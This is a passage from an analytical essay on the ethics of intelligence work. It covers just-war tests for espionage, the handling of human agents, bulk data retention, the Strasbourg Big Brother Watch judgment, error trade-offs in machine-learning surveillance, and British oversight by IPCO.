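In her 2024 response, Fabre said that it did not. She distinguishes an action that the facts justify from one that the available evidence justifies. A government with good evidence that another state is preparing an attack may spy on it, even if the evidence later proves misleading. The distinction also fits Miller's informant, because the evidence may have justified sending him even though the facts did not. Fabre would let the head of station go ahead if, in her best professional judgement, the danger of failing to save lives outweighs the danger of helping an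 unjust policy. This advice is usable, but it is close to the weighing of risks that Omand recommends.

Fabre withdrew a claim about the evidence an agency needs before it retrieves stored data. She also said her book should have explained what governments owe their officers, including the means to develop judgement and strength of character, and that Omand was "absolutely right" about this.

Fabre does not accept that moral categories are merely "artificial constructs", as Omand called them. Omand also said that democratic acceptance makes a code enforceable but doesn't justify it. Fabre asks why acceptance wouldn't be enough if the norms are only constructs. She separates what is morally right from what a professional code should permit in present conditions. The two can differ for good practical reasons, so the just war list might be a sensible code without being the foundation of intelligence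 ethics. Omand needs a similar distinction, because if a frightened government relaxes the code and the public agrees, he can say the change was wrong only by appealing to something outside the code.

The test of right authority shows how the two approaches can coexist. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist at Siemens, gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about German military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, but Fabre thinks he was justified, so authority can't be a fundamental requirement for spying. Omand describes authority as a practical, institutional requirement that lets overseers hold agencies to account. A government therefore still has good reason to forbid its own officers to act without authorisation, even if a volunteer like Mayer can be justified in doing so.

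### The officer and the agent

Scherf, of the University of St Andrews, thinks that Fabre's account, much like the just war list, gives too little guidance to the individual officer who runs human sources. He argues that it would end most espionage if applied strictly, because most espionage does not directly defend anyone's fundamental rights, and would permit almost any if applied loosely. Fabre accepts that much of what agencies do may be wrong on her account, but officers must still decide what to do in their daily work.

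Scherf's February 2026 article draws on the experiences of former CIA officers. James Olson told an interviewer that he had spent his career lying, manipulating and deceiving, and that he saw this as consistent with just war theory. Such officers also deceive their friends and families; Olson's children did not know what he did. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen recalled paying an agent for secrets and promising him safe passage abroad, knowing that the agent would be left behind. The agent was killed days later, and Mowatt-Larssen asked himself whether he was any better than the man he had sacrificed.

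Scherf argues that the just war principles become circular in such work. An officer should spy only on legitimate targets, but often has to spy on someone to find out whether that person is one. Bellaby's ladder doesn't remove the problem, because the officer needs intelligence to know when a more harmful method is justified. Police investigations also start from incomplete knowledge, and an agency can begin with public records before it deceives anyone. But with human sources, even the first approach may involve a lie, so the ladder has fewer harmless lower rungs.

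Scherf makes similar objections to discrimination and proportionality. In the search for Osama bin Laden, the CIA used medical staff who were vaccinating people in areas where he might be hiding. The staff had done nothing to deserve being drawn into espionage. A foreign service trying to identify Olson might have watched his children. Scherf thinks strict discrimination would forbid both and make human intelligence impossible. But under Omand's version, officers must assess and manage harm to people who are not targets, not avoid it altogether. That could permit some contact with a target's relatives and still count against using a vaccination programme. Scherf's objection about proportionality is harder to dismiss. Most human intelligence concerns remote threats or even allies, so an officer often has no definite harm to weigh against what happens to the agent.

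Instead of another list, Scherf proposes that officers take ultimate responsibility for what they do, and that they and their agencies treat peace as a shared aim. He wants agencies to discuss ethics at every level, invite subordinates to challenge decisions, and expect officers to refuse actions they find morally unacceptable, even if refusing harms them. His examples include the German military intelligence officers who conspired against Hitler, and two of their agents, Josef Müller and Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who had refused to spy for the Gestapo. Scherf suggests that an agency with a good moral reputation may attract better agents. But the conspirators faced an unusually clear evil, and Scherf acknowledges that most officers work in more ambiguous circumstances.

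Omand wrote in 2023 that he and Phythian had brought virtue ethics into the book because, in the end, "we rely on the personal value ethics of our intelligence officers". The British agencies also have ethics counsellors, and since 1987 their staff have been able to take matters of conscience to a counsellor appointed by the prime minister. Omand and Phythian disagree with Scherf partly about when conscience should come in. They rely on it most when the rules give no guidance or nobody is supervising, while Scherf wants officers' moral objections to influence the decision before an operation begins.

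Peace is a less certain guide. Scherf admits that people disagree about what it requires and that governments could abuse it. He also expects it to permit more spying than a rights-based approach would. Mowatt-Larssen could have believed that abandoning his agent served peace. Peake reports that Omand and Phythian discuss the importance of keeping commitments to agents, which bears more directly on that case. Their necessity test would also require an officer to ask whether the agency could get the secrets without making a promise it never meant to keep.

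## Stored data and analysis by machine, 2018 to 2026

An officer who deceives an agent knows who the agent is, but bulk access to data affects millions of people whom no officer will ever hear of. Writers on intelligence ethics disagree about when, if ever, this access harms them.

### When privacy is lost

Omand distinguishes bulk access from mass surveillance, which he defines as the persistent observation of a population or a sizeable part of it. He wrote in 2023 that mass surveillance would be unlawful in Britain and that successive senior judges had confirmed that GCHQ did not practise it, although they had found other faults, such as in how GCHQ destroyed material. He regards tapping a cable to find one person's messages as targeted intelligence gathering, even though the agency's machines have to sort through everyone else's traffic first.

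In his review of Omand and Phythian, Skerker takes Omand to claim that storing data does not meaningfully infringe anyone's rights. Skerker agrees that looking at a person's data is much more invasive than keeping it, but replies that nobody could look at it later if an agency had not kept it. A government with ten years of stored call records can search them for something nobody had in mind when the agency collected them.

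Fabre holds that something can harm a person who isn't aware of it and never will be, so bulk access may be harmful even if most people never notice it. If an officer secretly reads a stranger's love letters, the stranger has lost some privacy even if nothing else happens. It is less clear that a machine can do this kind of harm, and Fabre concludes that some aspects of mass surveillance involve no loss of privacy. But she sees a risk in storing innocent people's data at different stages of processing, because someone could then examine it. Other critics worry that people who know about bulk access will become guarded in what they write. Omand calls this an empirical matter and says he knows of no solid evidence that it significantly affects how the public uses the internet.

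Miller raises a different problem in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*. Agencies now apply machine learning to databases that consist mainly of innocent people's data. One defence is that only a machine "reads" most of it. People see only the items the machine picks out, and its selection supposedly means that those items meet the police standard of reasonable suspicion. Miller leaves open how good this defence is, but points out that even if it works, the agency is intruding on innocent people deliberately, as a means to an end. He thinks life matters much more than privacy, so he accepts this intrusion but not the deliberate killing of civilians. Because the intrusion is deliberate, "collateral intrusion" is a slightly misleading name for what bulk access does.

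Omand's later position partly agrees with Skerker's. He and Phythian wrote in 2022, and he repeated in 2023, that agencies must recognise that a bulk operation engages the public's privacy rights from the moment they start planning it. He thinks agencies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by designing algorithms carefully and destroying unexamined material after a set period. If storage affected nobody's rights, there would be no ethical reason for such a deadline.

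### The Strasbourg judgment

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* dealt with the same question in law. Its Grand Chamber gave judgment in May 2021, eight years after Snowden's disclosures. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life, and analysed bulk interception as a series of stages. 5 Essex Chambers' *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021) summarises these as interception and initial retention, filtering, examination, and continued retention and use. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) quotes the court's reference to "increasing degrees of intrusion" as an operation moves through the stages.

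On this approach, an agency intrudes as soon as it intercepts and stores a message, and it intrudes more when an analyst examines it. This is close to Skerker's view and compatible with what Omand wrote later, but it is incompatible with the claim that storage doesn't meaningfully affect rights.

The court did not forbid bulk interception. Milford (2021), a barrister, explains that it gave states wide latitude to decide what kind of interception they needed, but much less over the adequacy of the safeguards, which it assessed against eight criteria. The British system failed because nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception, and applications for warrants had not included the categories of search terms. Voorhoof (2021), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, reports that the system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources. In terms of the seven tests, the government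 lost largely on right authority. The missing categories also affected discrimination, because a minister who doesn't know what an agency will search for can't judge how many bystanders the search will affect.

The judgment concerned the rules in force before the 2016 Act, which had since added approval by a judge.

### The tests applied to algorithms

Omand and Phythian returned to their tests in "The technoethics of contemporary intelligence practice", a chapter in *National Security Intelligence and Ethics* (2022), edited by Miller, Regan and Walsh. They take the word "technoethics" from the philosopher Mario Bunge, who coined it in the 1970s. Their list now has six tests and omits just cause, and the test of necessity refers to "the authorized mission", as if the aim were already settled. That wording is awkward for a bulk system, which has no single mission. Omand and Phythian admit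 that the ethics of having such a capability are harder to determine than the ethics of using it, but they expect states to keep it anyway to defend themselves against digital threats.

Omand and Phythian compare several of the tests with medical ethics. A patient can consent to an operation after hearing the risks, but an agency can't ask a suspect for consent without ruining the surveillance. The public therefore has to consent collectively, through Parliament, after as open a debate as security allows. The same problem arises when agencies try out new techniques on real people's data. Omand and Phythian mention Optic Nerve, an unsuccessful GCHQ trial of a system for scraping still images from bulk data. Snowden's leaks exposed the trial. They think the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the agencies, should scrutinise proposals for such major trials in advance.

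Right intention requires officials to be scrupulously honest about the likely intrusion when they apply for permission. A reasonable prospect of success now depends partly on the data used to train an algorithm. If those data don't resemble the population the agency wants to search, the algorithm may select people with a bias of race, gender or culture, and Omand and Phythian warn that such biases can be hard to spot. For the principle of discrimination, they draw on the rule that an army must assess a new weapon before using it, to check that the weapon and its operator together can distinguish soldiers from civilians. They want the same kind of confidence in a new method of gathering digital intelligence.

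Omand and Phythian have the most trouble with right authority. They ask who should be held accountable if a machine learning system wrongly puts someone on a no-fly list: the coder who wrote the algorithm, the official in charge of the system, or the senior manager or minister who approved the policy. They don't choose among the three. They add that with the most advanced systems it may be hard to reconstruct how the machine reached its result, so an overseer might find a valid signature and still be unable to learn why the mistake happened. They place a heavy responsibility on the designers to make sure users understand what the system can do.

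### Choosing which errors to make

A system that sorts people can produce false negatives, real targets that it misses, as well as false positives. Making it less sensitive usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Omand argued in 2023 that the right balance is an ethical judgement, with no objective answer until one considers the consequences of each kind of mistake. An airport might accept stopping some innocent passengers to keep a terrorist off a plane. But he also expected such errors to fall disproportionately on particular ethnic or religious groups.

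The balance is easy to misjudge because real targets are rare. Omand and Phythian give the example of an antibody test that is right 95% of the time, both for people who have had an infection and for people who haven't. In a community of 500 where 5% have had it, about 24 of those 25 people will test positive, but so will about 24 of the other 475. A person who tests positive therefore has only a 50% chance of having the antibodies.

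Terrorists are much rarer than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency scans the data of 60 million people, of whom 3,000 are targets. Its algorithm catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 2,970 targets and about 60,000 other people, so fewer than 5% of its flags are right. The agency could make the algorithm more cautious, as in the second and third rows below.

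| Targets caught | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Targets missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 2,970 | about 60,000 | 30 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 2,700 | about 6,000 | 300 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 2,100 | about 600 | 900 | 78% |

Moving from the first row to the second spares about 54,000 innocent people and misses 270 more targets, or 200 people spared for each extra target missed. Moving from the second to the third spares only nine people for each extra target missed. Statistics can't determine whether sparing 200 people a false flag is worth missing one terrorist. The answer depends partly on what a flag leads to. If an analyst glances at a record and deletes it, the agency might reasonably choose the first row. If the police search the person's home, 60,000 false flags would be very hard to defend.

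The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, studied analysts' attitudes in 2022 and found that they generally considered false negatives worse than false positives. They became more tolerant of false positives when they were short of time or the stakes were high. This is understandable, since an analyst who misses an attacker may face an inquiry, while an innocent person who is wrongly flagged may never find out. But false positives also harm security. If each flag in the first row took an hour to check, the work would occupy about 37 analysts for a year, and they would spend nearly all of that time on innocent people.

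### What the errors do to the tests

The algorithm in the first row correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people, but only 4.7% of the people it flags are flagged correctly. That is far below the "highly likely" that the sliding scale in *Principled Spying* requires before an analyst listens to someone's calls, though a flag might justify a less intrusive check. The figures also weaken the defence Miller describes, that a flag amounts to reasonable suspicion simply because the machine produced it.

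The agency can reduce false flags by scanning fewer people. If it first used other intelligence to pick out 100,000 people, 1,000 of them real targets, the same algorithm would flag 990 targets and about 99 others, so 91% of its flags would be right. The agency would miss the 2,000 targets outside that group. Narrowing the search therefore improves discrimination but can reduce the prospect of success.

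Proportionality raises the question of whether to add up small intrusions. The Court of Appeal considered this in 2020, in a Mr Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He argued that the court should consider everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people affected, because proportionality was "not a question of simple multiplication". *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) discusses this ruling alongside the objection that such systems place whole groups under surveillance, so intrusions that are negligible individually may be disproportionate together.

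The ruling is weaker support for bulk analysis than it seems, because Bridges complained only about the effect on himself and the judges addressed only that complaint. A minister who signs a bulk warrant is deciding for everyone whose data the agency will scan, and has no similar reason to consider one person at a time. The 2016 Act has special rules for bulk personal datasets because most of the people in them are unlikely to be of interest to the agency.

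For right authority, the important decision may be which row of the table to use. In the example, whoever sets the algorithm's threshold decides whether it will wrongly flag 600 people or 60,000. If a technician sets it after the minister and the judge have approved the warrant, the minister and the judge have not really authorised the most serious part of the intrusion. Including the expected error rates in the application would give them something definite to approve, and would partly answer Omand and Phythian's question about who is accountable.

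### Assessing intrusion by machine

Janjeva and colleagues tried to turn such questions into a method for the Turing Institute's security centre. They interviewed 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, and found no agreement on whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it mattered that a machine could make the first selection without anyone being aware of the data. A law enforcement lawyer proposed a stricter starting point, that an agency should never have a computer do anything it would forbid a person to do. In a 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva had described a similar division between the hope that AI would reduce the amount of personal data people need to look at and the view that collecting, storing and processing the data is intrusive however the agency does it.

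Janjeva and colleagues leave the matter open, but recommend asking about six things: the datasets, the results, human inspection, the tool's design, data management, and the time and resources available. They also point out that agencies assess proportionality case by case, which can miss the combined effect of several systems that feed into one another. One system might infer who a person's friends are, a second might track the person's movements, and a third might use both results to score the person as a threat. Each could pass its own assessment, although together they would reveal far more than any of them alone. As a start, they suggest that organisations count their automated systems and map the connections between them.

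Many of the lawyers they interviewed distrusted numerical measures of intrusion, and one interviewee warned of "false confidence". The warning applies to the table above, because an agency rarely knows how many real targets there are. If there were only 300 among the 60 million, fewer than 0.5% of the people flagged in the first row would be real targets. Still, a rough calculation with a range of assumptions would show when a system is bound to flag mostly innocent people, and an official relying on judgement alone might not notice this.

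Calder also chairs the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The panel built on this work in IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, published in 2025. The framework gives officials questions to consider when they conceive, develop and operate a model, and when they use its results. It does not replace the legal test of proportionality, and IPCO states that it is not official policy, so an agency can disregard it without breaking any rule.

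### British practice

GCHQ published a paper on the ethics of AI in February 2021, in which it committed itself to fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability. Parliament changed the law with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, most of which came into force that October.

The amendments created two new sets of rules for bulk personal datasets. One covers data in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The definition of each category is important because a judicial commissioner can approve these datasets by category as well as individually. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the agencies submitted some draft categories for review before the rules took effect, and IPCO had concerns about the definitions.

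IPCO also disagreed in part with the government about machine learning. A draft code of practice suggested that using a dataset to build and test models could be relevant to whether people had a low expectation of privacy in it. Some of the people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed had similarly reasoned that developing a tool intrudes less than using it to reach a conclusion about someone. IPCO accepted that the use was relevant, but said that it might count against a low expectation of privacy, depending on the model's purpose. People might not mind if an agency used the holiday photographs they had posted online to train a system to recognise buildings, but they might object strongly if it trained the system to recognise faces.

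The other set of rules covers datasets that the agencies examine while someone else, such as a company, holds them. This complicates the dispute about storage, since an agency can search the data without keeping any of it. A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the access, but the agencies may know little about what a dataset contains before they apply. They also don't want to leave a trail showing whom they searched for, and IPCO accepts that auditing the searches will often be technically impossible or operationally undesirable. Approval in advance matters more as a result, because overseers have less chance to discover mistakes afterwards.

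According to IPCO, judicial commissioners in 2024 approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered, all 24 for bulk communications data, and 158 of 159 for bulk personal datasets. They also approved all 29 for bulk equipment interference, a power that GCHQ had never used when Anderson reviewed it in 2016. Across all powers, they refused 13 applications and asked for more information on 93, some of which may be among the 13 refused. The low refusal rate could mean that the agencies prepare their applications carefully or that the commissioners are too lenient, and the figures alone can't show which.

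In the vast majority of their bulk warrants, the agencies list every government-approved purpose for which analysts may examine the data. This makes it hard to weigh an intrusion against its aim. IPCO was satisfied that the practice met the legal test, but it has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific.

IPCO has also begun to oversee AI directly. In 2024 it defined which systems fall within its remit, including AI features in ordinary commercial software, and its inspectors now use this definition. IPCO (2025) is particularly concerned that AI may increase the number of people whom the authorities can investigate. IPCO has taken on this work even though its budget fell by about 4% in 2025/26, to £15.31 million.

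Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that research by the Turing Institute's security centre had found low public awareness of the agencies' work, so people may know little about these methods. That is a problem for Omand and Phythian's idea of collective consent through Parliament, because people can hardly debate methods they have not heard of.

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, is a much harsher assessment. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that AI can probably analyse people's feelings, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It compares the possible change in surveillance to the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s. Privacy International argues that British governments are reluctant to regulate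 AI and exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules they do make, so the agencies are using it "with few guardrails or consequences".

The researchers worked from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, and acknowledge that they had to infer much of what the agencies do. Ministers had given a more favourable picture eleven months earlier, in a statement of 16 December 2025 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), which described IPCO's annual report as positive about how authorities had used their powers. The two assessments partly concern different things, since an agency can comply with the 2016 Act even if few rules deal specifically with AI. Privacy International's complaint about secrecy is easier to support than its complaint about guardrails, because the agencies still need warrants for bulk data and IPCO's inspectors now ask about AI. But IPCO's chapter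 on technology describes only how inspectors identify AI systems, not what they have found.
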